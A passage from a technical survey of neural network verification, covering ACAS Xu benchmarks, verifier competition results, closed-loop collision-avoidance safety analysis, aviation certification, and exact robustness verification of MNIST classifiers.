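A verifier need not cut every input, but cutting only a few pixels achieves very little. If every input contributes equally to the output's spread, halving one of five input ranges narrows that spread by 10 per cent. Halving one of 784 narrows it by 0.06 per cent, and one of 3,072 by 0.016 per cent.

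Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Out of 1,000 test images, it proved 956 robust at a radius of 1 (presumably one of the 256 brightness levels) and 721 at a radius of 2. As the radius increased to 5, the share fell quickly towards zero and more runs timed out. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which builds on ReluVal, attributes this to bisecting inputs, which becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Verifiers for image networks mostly split on neurons instead.

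### Computing the exact set of outputs

The other technique follows the whole box through the network and works out exactly which outputs it can produce. To do this, a verifier needs a way of describing sets that is easy to update at every layer. A star set consists of all the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For an ACAS Xu property, the first star has five vectors, one for each input, and its inequalities keep each coefficient within the input's range.

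A layer's weights and biases change only the star's centre and vectors, not its inequalities. The verifier then takes the neurons one at a time and uses linear programs to find each one's input range. If a neuron is stable, the verifier either leaves its value unchanged or sets it to 0. If it is unstable, the verifier splits the star into two copies. It adds the inequality that the neuron's input is at least 0 to one copy. It adds the opposite inequality to the other copy and sets the neuron's value there to 0.

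For the two-neuron network, the first star is x = α with α between −1 and 1. The first neuron splits it at α = 0. In the lower part the second neuron is inactive, so the output is 0. The second neuron splits the upper part at α = 0.5, which leaves two stars with outputs α and 1 − α. Together, the three stars produce exactly the outputs from 0 to 0.5, so y ≤ 0.6 holds. If the property had been y ≤ 0.45, the same stars would have given every counterexample, because each value of α identifies the input that produced the output.

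The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, but the verifier discards empty ones, so each remaining star corresponds to a real region of the input box. The linear programs are also small, with five variables for an ACAS Xu network, compared with 610 for Reluplex.

Star sets can also give a quick approximation. Instead of splitting, the verifier adds a new coefficient for each unstable neuron and limits it with the triangle relaxation, so there is only ever one star. *NNV* (2020), which introduces a verifier of that name, compares the exact and approximate versions on properties 3 and 4, using four processor cores. The exact version proved each property on 42 of the 45 networks and found it violated on the other three, taking 23 minutes for property 3 and 8 minutes for property 4. The approximate version took only 52 seconds for property 3 and 19 seconds for property 4, but proved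 them on only 29 and 32 networks respectively. Zonotopes, a simpler kind of set that is always symmetric about its centre, proved property 3 on two networks and property 4 on one.

Exact sets alone did not make the benchmark easy. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) describes another exact star-set program, which timed out on three networks when checking property 2. The verifier nnenum, by Stanley Bak and colleagues, was much faster because it avoids exact computation where it can. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes how it combines three types of zonotope with approximate star sets and splits ReLUs in parallel. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that nnenum verifies all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop.

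Katz and colleagues had meanwhile replaced Reluplex with Marabou. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) presents an exact method that represents sets by their corners, edges and faces. According to the 2021 review, it outperformed Reluplex, Marabou and the exact star-set method on these networks. Because properties 1 and 2 cover the same inputs, the method can compute the exact set of outputs once and check both properties against it.

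### From days to seconds

The table compares three verifiers on the same properties. The times for Reluplex and ReluVal come from Wang and colleagues, whose Reluplex figures differ somewhat from the original ones. The 2026 times come from Ladner and colleagues and are for PyRAT, which computes bounds with zonotopes and can split the inputs when the problem is small. Where a property covers several networks, the time is the total for all of them.

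| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal (2018) | PyRAT (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 123 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| 3 | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 0.9 minutes |
| 4 | 42 | 3.9 hours | 7.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 6.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours | 2 seconds |
| 9 | 1 | 32 hours | 4.3 hours | 2 seconds |
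| 10 | 1 | 6.6 hours | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |

Wang and colleagues describe ReluVal as 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but that figure is far off for some properties. On property 2, which the table omits, ReluVal took 33 hours and was barely faster than Reluplex. The total time for all ten original properties fell only about sixfold, from at least 314 hours to 49. ReluVal also had the advantage of running on 8 or 16 cores (the paper gives both numbers), since it can easily process separate boxes on separate cores, while Reluplex's search is hard to divide up.

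The 2026 figures need similar care. PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual cores and a graphics processor (GPU), and its times exclude the 7.5 seconds it takes to start up on each run.

A GPU is not essential, though. In the same competition, nnenum ran on 64 virtual cores without one and proved property 1 on all 45 networks in about eight minutes, roughly 900 times faster than Reluplex. If Reluplex used one core, dividing the work perfectly among 64 would explain a factor of 64. Better algorithms and faster cores would explain the remaining factor of about 14, and probably more, since parallel programs rarely divide their work perfectly. On most instances of properties 3 and 4, nnenum took less than half a second and was faster than all three tools that solved the whole benchmark.

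### The 2026 results

Of the 186 instances, 139 hold and 47 are violated. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance.

| Tool | Reported as holding | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 96.2% |
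| ACT | 132 | 46 | 95.7% |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 95.2% |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 84.4% |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 63.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 45.7% |

SobolBox is not really comparable with the others, because it samples inputs, so its "holds" verdicts are not proofs. Agate's counterexamples were missing because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so fully solving this benchmark no longer requires years of work on a verifier.

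SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then computes bounds once, without splitting. Its attack found 38 of the 47 violations. In 2018, a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner had found at most 24 of 40 violations in tests by Wang and colleagues, even with 50 starting points. SuperSimple's bounds proved 54 of the 84 true instances of properties 3 and 4, but none of the other properties, including property 1 with its very large box. NNV's approximate star sets had already proved 61 of those 84 instances in 2020. Computing bounds in a single pass still seems to prove no more on these networks than it did then, and the progress seems to have come from splitting quickly.

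The results also settle the five instances that Reluplex left undecided. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four where Reluplex ran out of time. Property 7 is violated, so network N₁,₉ sometimes advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

The better tools now differ on only a few instances. Ladner and colleagues list the instances by number, but the verdicts are consistent with an order that runs through all 45 networks for property 1, then for property 2, and so on. If that is the order, the hardest instance is property 2 on network N₃,₃. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each needed 13 seconds to prove it, Vibecheck 18, NeuralSAT 43 and nnenum 67, and the other eight tools gave no answer. Eight tools also failed on property 6, and seven failed on each of three other instances: property 2 on N₄,₂, property 3 on N₁,₁ and property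 7. CORA failed only on N₃,₃ and property 6. By contrast, α,β-CROWN found most of the counterexamples in about 0.3 seconds.

The result for N₄,₂ also settles an old disagreement. Katz and colleagues had reported that this network violates property 2. Wang and colleagues attributed that violation, and another on N₅,₃, to rounding errors and concluded that both networks satisfy the property. They appear to have been right about N₄,₂ but wrong about N₅,₃, since several tools produced counterexamples for it in 2026.

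### Harder questions about the same networks

With the original properties solved, researchers have started to ask questions that involve two networks, or two runs of the same network. Until 2026, the competition's file format for properties could not express these directly. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Daggitt (2026) sets out the theory behind a more expressive version, and the 2026 competition included two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu instances that need it. The organisers had not received descriptions of either set when they published the results, so the sets' names are the best guide to what they test.

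The "isomorphic" set appears to compare pairs of networks with the same architecture. Such a comparison involves twice as many ReLUs, and the verifier has to track how both outputs depend on the shared inputs, which is the problem symbolic intervals were meant to solve. If two networks each produce scores between 0 and 10, separate bounds allow the scores to differ by up to 10, even if the networks are identical.

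α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding four violations. PyRAT solved 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Two tools with perfect scores on the original benchmark therefore failed on at least a fifth of the new one, with only slightly less time per instance (about 100 seconds).

The "monotonic" set presumably tests whether raising an input always moves an output in the same direction. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck and NNV each found violations in all 50 instances, and CORA found them in 47. A good attack is therefore enough to get full marks, and the set doesn't measure how well a verifier can prove monotonicity.

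### Larger networks

The complete solution of ACAS Xu shows that exact verification is now routine for networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether other networks can be verified. The 2026 competition also included image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. They too have only five inputs, and the properties allow each to vary only slightly. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. On classifiers for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the best tool solved 160 of 200 instances. These classifiers have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 inputs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes the easiest images.

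The number of inputs is only part of the explanation. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. Its developers applied it to instances from ACAS Xu and several image benchmarks, and entered the originals and the rewritten versions together as a set of 120. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT, which had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu instance, solved 78 per cent.

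## What the ACAS Xu proofs say about aircraft safety

A proof that property 3 holds on an ACAS Xu network concerns one advisory in a head-on encounter. A verifier for single networks supplies only part of the evidence needed to show that the whole controller keeps aircraft apart, or that an aviation authority could approve it for use.

Once a second, the controller runs one of the 45 networks and issues its advisory. Both aircraft then move, so each advisory affects the next input and which network receives it. Engineers call this a closed loop. An encounter that starts at the edge of the system's range can last a minute or more and involve sixty or more advisories. Property 3 would still hold if the networks advised a strong left turn, then a strong right, then a strong left again, while the aircraft flew almost straight into the intruder.

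The properties that Reluplex checked are therefore "only sanity checks", as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) puts it. To guarantee safety, an analysis has to include the motion of the aircraft.

### Following encounters forwards

Some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source imitations. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Their networks are smaller than the ACAS Xu ones, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

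The method divides all possible encounters into small cells. For each cell and each network, the verifier ReluVal computes which advisories the network could give within the cell. Starting from every cell where an encounter can begin, the method computes where the aircraft could be one second later under any of those advisories and marks every cell that this region touches. It then repeats the step from the marked cells. If the marked set stops changing and contains no near mid-air collision, none can happen. Because the method marks whole cells, it also includes some encounters that cannot occur, so a collision in the marked set does not prove that one can happen.

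Proofs about single networks thus become part of a larger proof, which needs a great many of them. VerticalCAS took 52.5 million ReluVal queries and 5.5 hours of processor time, and HorizontalCAS took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours.

Both systems were safe under the basic assumptions. VerticalCAS kept at least 390 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft met horizontally, and HorizontalCAS kept 1,046 feet of horizontal separation. But these results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the vertical study, the intruder flies level. In the horizontal study, it flies in a straight line at 185 feet per second while the ownship flies at 200, and with equal speeds the method could no longer prove safety.

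The safety proof for VerticalCAS held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof for HorizontalCAS failed when turn rates deviated even slightly from their expected values. With retrained networks that alerted more often, it held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second.

Pilot delay exposed a different kind of fault. With a three-second delay, VerticalCAS could allow a near mid-air collision because its advice kept reversing. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. By the time the pilot reacts to the descent advisory, the ownship has passed above the intruder and the system is advising a climb. Each advisory is sensible when the network gives it, so checking advisories one at a time would not reveal the fault. Julian and Kochenderfer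 restored the proof by adding a rule that prevents a second reversal. In HorizontalCAS, a position error of up to 5 per cent also made the proof fail, again because the networks might alternate between strong left and strong right.

### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves, over their full range of speeds. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. The sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately, turning at exactly the advised rate or flying straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". A controller that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better with slow pilots and noisy sensors.

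The method works backwards from collisions to find how they could have come about, rather than following all encounters forwards. It also rounds each situation to a point on a grid before the network receives it, so finding out what a network does in a region only requires running it on a finite number of points.

1. Divide all possible collisions into small pieces. The first attempt used 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Counting the five possible last advisories, and whether the aircraft are level with each other or converging in altitude, this gave 1,267,200 pieces.
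2. For one piece, move both aircraft back by one second, using the turn that the last advisory ordered. With a fixed turn rate this calculation is exact, and it uses the same star sets as some network verifiers.
3. Run each of the five networks that could have issued that advisory on the grid points covering these earlier positions. Discard the points where the network gives a different advisory.
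4. If any remaining point has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system has a path from a normal start to a collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the positions that remain.
5. If every piece runs out of earlier positions, the rounded system is safe.
6. If step 4 finds a path, replay it from the start without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, make the grid finer and search again.

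Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe, but the search usually found a real collision within a minute.

In the most worrying encounter, the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 1,200 kilometres per hour), while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (125 kilometres per hour). Their starting positions and speeds imply that they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both flew straight on. After seven seconds, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, the controller orders a weak right turn. It keeps ordering right turns for the next 54 seconds. By then the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the two are 254 feet apart.

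Another collision probably comes from how the input represents angles. An intruder directly behind the ownship can be at either 180 or −180 degrees, which are opposite ends of the network's input range. As the intruder passes behind the ownship from one side to the other, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft later collide. In a third encounter, the controller orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow ownship still does not get clear.

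These three encounters take place at constant altitude, so they use only the five networks for a time of zero, N₁,₁ to N₅,₁. Properties 1, 3 and 4 have been proved for all five, yet the controller could steer an aircraft into a collision.

In the fourth encounter, the ownship flies fast, at 964 feet per second, and the difference in altitude changes. The controller goes through ten networks in 75 seconds and ends with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, barely inside the 500-foot limit. This result is less certain than the others because Bak and Tran list the sixth of the nine time values used to select a network as 50 seconds, while the designers list it as 40. The intended controller would therefore have switched networks at slightly different moments.

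The method produced a safety proof for ownships flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the controller with rounding, and Bak and Tran note that it does not apply to the original networks. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet in that time, twice the width of the collision zone.

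Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters, as many as Julian and colleagues had in their original evaluation, and repeated this 100 times. At constant altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, mostly between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In the 150 million constant-altitude simulations, no colliding ownship flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

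### How much the word "unsafe" means

Bak and Tran call a controller unsafe if it allows even one collision. Aviation authorities instead use the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025; not the Katz who worked on Reluplex) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold if one aircraft carries it and 62-fold if both do. TCAS is mandatory, but it would be unsafe by Bak and Tran's definition because it doesn't prevent every collision.

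There are also collisions that no controller can prevent. In some situations, the optimised tables behind ACAS X give no advisory because no manoeuvre would help. The tail chase is more serious because the aircraft would have missed each other without the system. A system that causes a few such collisions can still have a good risk ratio if it prevents many more. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) comes closer to the authorities' measure by assigning probabilities to the aircraft's movements and deriving probabilistic guarantees for networks based on VerticalCAS.

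Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the table they imitate, so the result also does not show that compressing the table into networks caused the collisions. The table might steer the ownship the same way.

The result also does not apply to ACAS Xu as standardised. The standard dates from December 2020 and is numbered ED-275 in Europe and DO-386 in the United States. The ACAS X systems choose their advisories from tables, and Katz, Moss and colleagues mention neural networks only as a way researchers have explored to compress these tables. Unlike the benchmark networks, the standardised system also gives vertical advisories, allows for uncertainty about where the intruder is, and coordinates its manoeuvres with other equipped aircraft.

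The benchmark networks and the standardised system also differ in their operating conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The intruder flies faster than that in three of the four published collisions. In the fourth, the encounter with the jump in angle, it flies at 390 feet per second. The standard also requires the system to detect head-on traffic from 14 nautical miles away, while the benchmark networks cover 10. So the proofs and the collisions both concern an early prototype, and they are not evidence for or against the safety of the standardised system.

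### Closed-loop verification in 2026

The main public test of closed-loop tools is a category of ARCH-COMP, a competition that does not rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, including a car's cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The benchmarks do not include the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The most similar benchmark is a version of VerticalCAS with nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs.

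The starting conditions are narrow. The ownship is between 129 and 133 feet above the intruder and descending at one of four speeds, with 25 seconds left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The property requires that the two stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for the next ten seconds. A pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, which most of the tools cannot handle efficiently, so they assume that the pilot always chooses the middle one or always the one that brings the aircraft closest. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both obtained these results:

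| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Holds | Holds |
| 22.5 | Holds | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Each verdict took less than half a second. A third tool, JuliaReach, tried only the middle acceleration and agreed.

The violations look like failures of the networks, but the last two rows have another explanation. Suppose the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up with the strongest acceleration the benchmark allows, a third of gravity or 10.73 feet per second squared. After two seconds its height above the intruder is

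129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.73 × 2² ≈ 99.5 feet,

which already violates the property. No network could have passed, and the faster descent is worse still. The violation is not a near mid-air collision either, because at least 15 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. As with property 2 of the original ten, the property seems badly chosen.

Progress on the other benchmarks is slow. The set of solved instances is essentially the same as in 2025, and the main change is that JuliaReach became faster. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them much smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. They are hard to verify partly because any looseness in the bounds at one step enlarges the set of states the tool must consider at the next. On the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed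 set of possible positions grew too large to prove anything, and no other tool solved the benchmark. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, and JuliaReach was inconclusive.

### What regulators ask of learned components

Approval of a collision-avoidance system depends on much more than an analysis of its decision logic. In the usual process, as Katz, Moss and colleagues describe it, standards bodies first agree on the required performance, with manufacturers, pilots and regulators taking part. Aviation authorities then issue instructions for building the equipment and approve its installation on each type of aircraft. The evidence comes from large-scale simulation and flight tests. For ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, developers flew 279 scripted encounters and later ran a nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations.

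Neural networks do not fit easily into this process. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing standards, such as DO-178 for aircraft software, are designed for software developed from requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have made learned components compatible with conventional assurance only for selected applications, up to level C, the middle of five criticality levels.

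The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects of developers in a concept paper, the second issue of which appeared in 2024. Christensen and colleagues single out three of its objectives. LM-04 is to quantify limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. LM-10 is to verify the trained model against its requirements, and IMP-11 is to do the same for the version that will run on the aircraft, where rounding may differ. The model must also behave stably across all the conditions it is designed for, which no finite set of tests can establish.

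Formal proofs fit most naturally under the two verification objectives, provided someone can write the requirements as properties. This is hard for most networks, but the table that ACAS Xu imitates is an unusually complete specification. The ten properties cover only parts of the table's behaviour. A stronger requirement is that the network give the same advisory as the table for every input.

No network meets that requirement on its own, so engineers have combined a network with a small table in what they call a safety net. The network handles most situations, and the small table stores the ones it gets wrong. In an early version that Christensen and colleagues describe, the developers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check that the network agreed with the original lookup table throughout each box. Any box without a proof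 went into the small table. These proofs contribute directly to a certification argument, but only for aircraft at the same altitude flying at two fixed speeds.

Christensen and colleagues run their networks on every point of the grid on which the table is defined and store each error, so they need no verifier. For their version of HorizontalCAS, the networks were right on 99.65 per cent of the points, and the complete system took up 4.76 megabytes. In flight, the system would round each situation to the nearest grid point, so it would never use the networks anywhere else. They argue that this satisfies all three objectives by construction, but that is their reading of the concept paper, not a decision by EASA. Their system is also far smaller than the standardised ACAS Xu. One part of their system has 53,792 grid points, and they estimate that a comparable part of ACAS Xu would have about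 1.2 billion.

The rules are unfinished. EASA has consulted on a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their planned standard for machine learning in aircraft equipment, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming that August, and EUROCAE plans supporting documents into 2027.

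Even a network that matches the table perfectly might not prevent collisions, because it would reproduce any mistakes in the table. The evidence that the table keeps aircraft apart still has to come from simulations, flight tests and closed-loop analysis.

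## MNIST networks and exact verification

Writing the ACAS Xu properties required people who understood aircraft encounters, and even they chose property 2 badly. For image classifiers, verification researchers adopted an existing question, whether small changes to an image can change its label. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, had long been asking this, often about MNIST, and verification researchers adopted that dataset too.

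### Why MNIST

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that on every network studied, including MNIST classifiers, each image tried had a misclassified version that a person could hardly tell from the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, generated such images with little computation, using a single gradient-based step, and added them to the training data. Later versions of this method, called adversarial training, use stronger attacks such as PGD.

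Attacks alone could not show whether a defence worked. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) describes a network that looked robust to the algorithm that had generated its adversarial training examples but less robust to a different one, apparently because it had overfitted to those examples. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that new attacks had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. A proof of local robustness covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

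MNIST suited the verifiers of the time because even a tiny network can read digits well. Carlini and colleagues used one with three hidden layers of 24 neurons, which was 97 per cent accurate. They used Reluplex to search for the smallest change that would turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, but even on this small network it finished only 38 of the 90 searches. *DeepSafe* (2017), which ran Reluplex on regions around clusters of MNIST images, allowed 12 hours for each region.

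Local robustness properties also don't need an expert to write them. Once someone picks a radius, the test set supplies 10,000 properties for any network. But each property covers very little of the input space. The box for ACAS Xu property 1 takes up about one part in 5,000 of its input space, while a box of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image, with pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), takes up less than one part in 10⁵⁴⁷. Most of the space outside the MNIST boxes is noise that a digit classifier doesn't need to handle, but it also contains the digits that people will write in future. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that the boxes around known images may contain no unseen test images.

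### Encoding a ReLU with a switch

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one to describe a network exactly. Take a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, and call its output a. Add a switch s that must be either 0 or 1, and require

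a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u · s, and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When the switch s is 0, the neuron is inactive, and the first and third inequalities force a to be 0. When s is 1, the neuron is active, and the second and fourth force a to equal z.

Suppose z lies between −1 and 3. The last two inequalities become a ≤ 3s and a ≤ z + 1 − s. If z is 1, the switch s cannot be 0, because a would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. So s is 1 and a is 1, as it should be. If z is −0.5, setting s to 1 would require a to be at most −0.5 and at least 0, so s must be 0 and a is 0.

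To check an image, the verifier constrains each pixel to its permitted range and searches for an input that gives some wrong class a higher score than the right one. The solver first allows the 0-1 switches to take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. If that program has no solution, the image is robust. If the solution has fractional switches, the solver continues by branch and bound, trying 0 and 1 separately for one switch at a time.

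Fractional switches give exactly the triangle relaxation, so the bounds l and u determine how far a can stray from the neuron's real output. In the example with z = 1, setting s to 0.5 lets a reach 1.5, when the real output is 1. With bounds of −3 and 3, a could reach 2, and with bounds of −100 and 100 it could reach 50.5. Loose bounds on one layer also loosen the bounds on the next. If better bounds showed that z is never negative, the neuron would need no switch.

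Earlier encodings had the same structure but looser bounds. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) already looked for smaller constants by analysing several layers together. Tjeng and colleagues start with fast interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs for tighter bounds only on neurons whose state is still uncertain. They also compute the bounds for the small box around each image instead of for all possible images.

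They measured the effect of these choices on a network with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Using linear programs from the start raised that to 7.8 seconds, and computing bounds for all possible images raised it to 58. Replacing l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, raised it to 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times as long as the full method. In the example above, this last change would only replace −1 by −3.

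### Networks trained to be provable

The network in that test came from *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), which changed the training instead of the verifier. Its method lowers an upper bound on the network's loss anywhere in the box around each training image, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on the image itself.

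Wong and Kolter get this bound from the triangle relaxation. For each wrong class, a linear program finds the smallest margin by which the correct class can win. Solving all these programs during training would take too long, but each has a companion problem, its dual, and any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the margin. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution. The training loss uses these worst-case margins in place of the real ones, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the margins that the relaxation can prove.

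They trained a small network with two convolutional layers in both ways and tested it at a radius of 0.1:

| Training | Test error | Error under PGD attack | Certified upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Provable | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The bound of 100 per cent for the ordinary network is useless, since no error rate can be higher. No attack within the radius can push the other network's error above 5.82 per cent. Training that network took five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

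Tjeng and colleagues ran an exact solver on this network, although Wong and Kolter had thought such solvers would be prohibitively difficult to scale to networks of this size. The solver found adversarial examples for 438 of the 10,000 test images and proved the other 9,562 robust, which gives an exact error of 4.38 per cent. This was the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at this radius, and computing it took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

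### What makes a network hard to verify

The same solver did much worse on some smaller networks. The table shows the results at a radius of 0.1, with solving time limited to 1,200 seconds per image. The number of unstable ReLUs is an average over the test images, because it depends on the box. "Semidefinite" refers to another way of training for provability that uses a different relaxation.

| Hidden layers | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Images decided | Seconds per image |
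|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Wong–Kolter | 4,804 | 121 | 100% | 3.5 |
| Two of 200 neurons | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 100% | 3.7 |
| Large convolutional | Wong–Kolter | 48,064 | 312 | 99.99% | 46 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 97.00% | 136 |
| One of 500 neurons | Semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 83.55% | 312 |

The total number of ReLUs barely predicts verification time. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but one took nearly 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slower network has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs.

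This is expected, since only unstable neurons need switches in the encoding. Each switch can double the number of cases, so stabilising neurons shrinks the worst case multiplicatively, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out. Stabilising ten more neurons divides it by 1,024. In practice the search rarely comes close to the worst case. On the small Wong–Kolter network, the solver settled more than 95 per cent of the images without splitting on any switch, and the hardest image took 1,387 steps.

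The number of unstable neurons is an imperfect predictor of solve time. The network with a single hidden layer has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the large convolutional one, but took almost seven times as long to verify. One difference is that bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes for the convolutional network, and none for the other. Small weights also slowed the solver. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in the single hidden layer to zero, along with a quarter of those in the output layer, the time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the test error barely changed.

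The radius also affects how hard a network is to verify, but less when the network is trained for it. Tjeng and colleagues tested the small convolutional architecture after Wong–Kolter training for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The number of unstable neurons stayed between 116 and 173, and the mean verification time stayed below eight seconds, but the test error rose from 1.89 to 26.13 per cent. (Wong and Kolter reported 1.80 per cent for the network trained at 0.1.) A network is much harder to verify beyond the radius it was trained for. In the network trained at 0.1, the number of unstable neurons jumps once the radius passes 0.102.

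### Training for stable neurons

If unstable neurons make verification slow, training can try to reduce their number directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty to the training loss for every ReLU:

−tanh(1 + u · l).

The product u · l is negative only when the bounds have opposite signs, which is when the neuron is unstable. For bounds of −1 and 3 the penalty is about 0.96, and for bounds of 1 and 3 it is about −1. The penalty falls smoothly as a neuron approaches stability, so it provides a useful gradient, which a count of unstable neurons would not.

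Xiao and colleagues applied this penalty after three simpler changes, all on the small convolutional architecture. The first is an ℓ₁ penalty, which drives many weights towards zero. The second sets near-zero weights to exactly zero. The third replaces ReLUs that are active on fewer than 10 per cent of the training images with a constant zero, and those that are inactive on fewer than 10 per cent with a copy of their input. The table shows how each step affected the solver of Tjeng and colleagues at a radius of 0.1.

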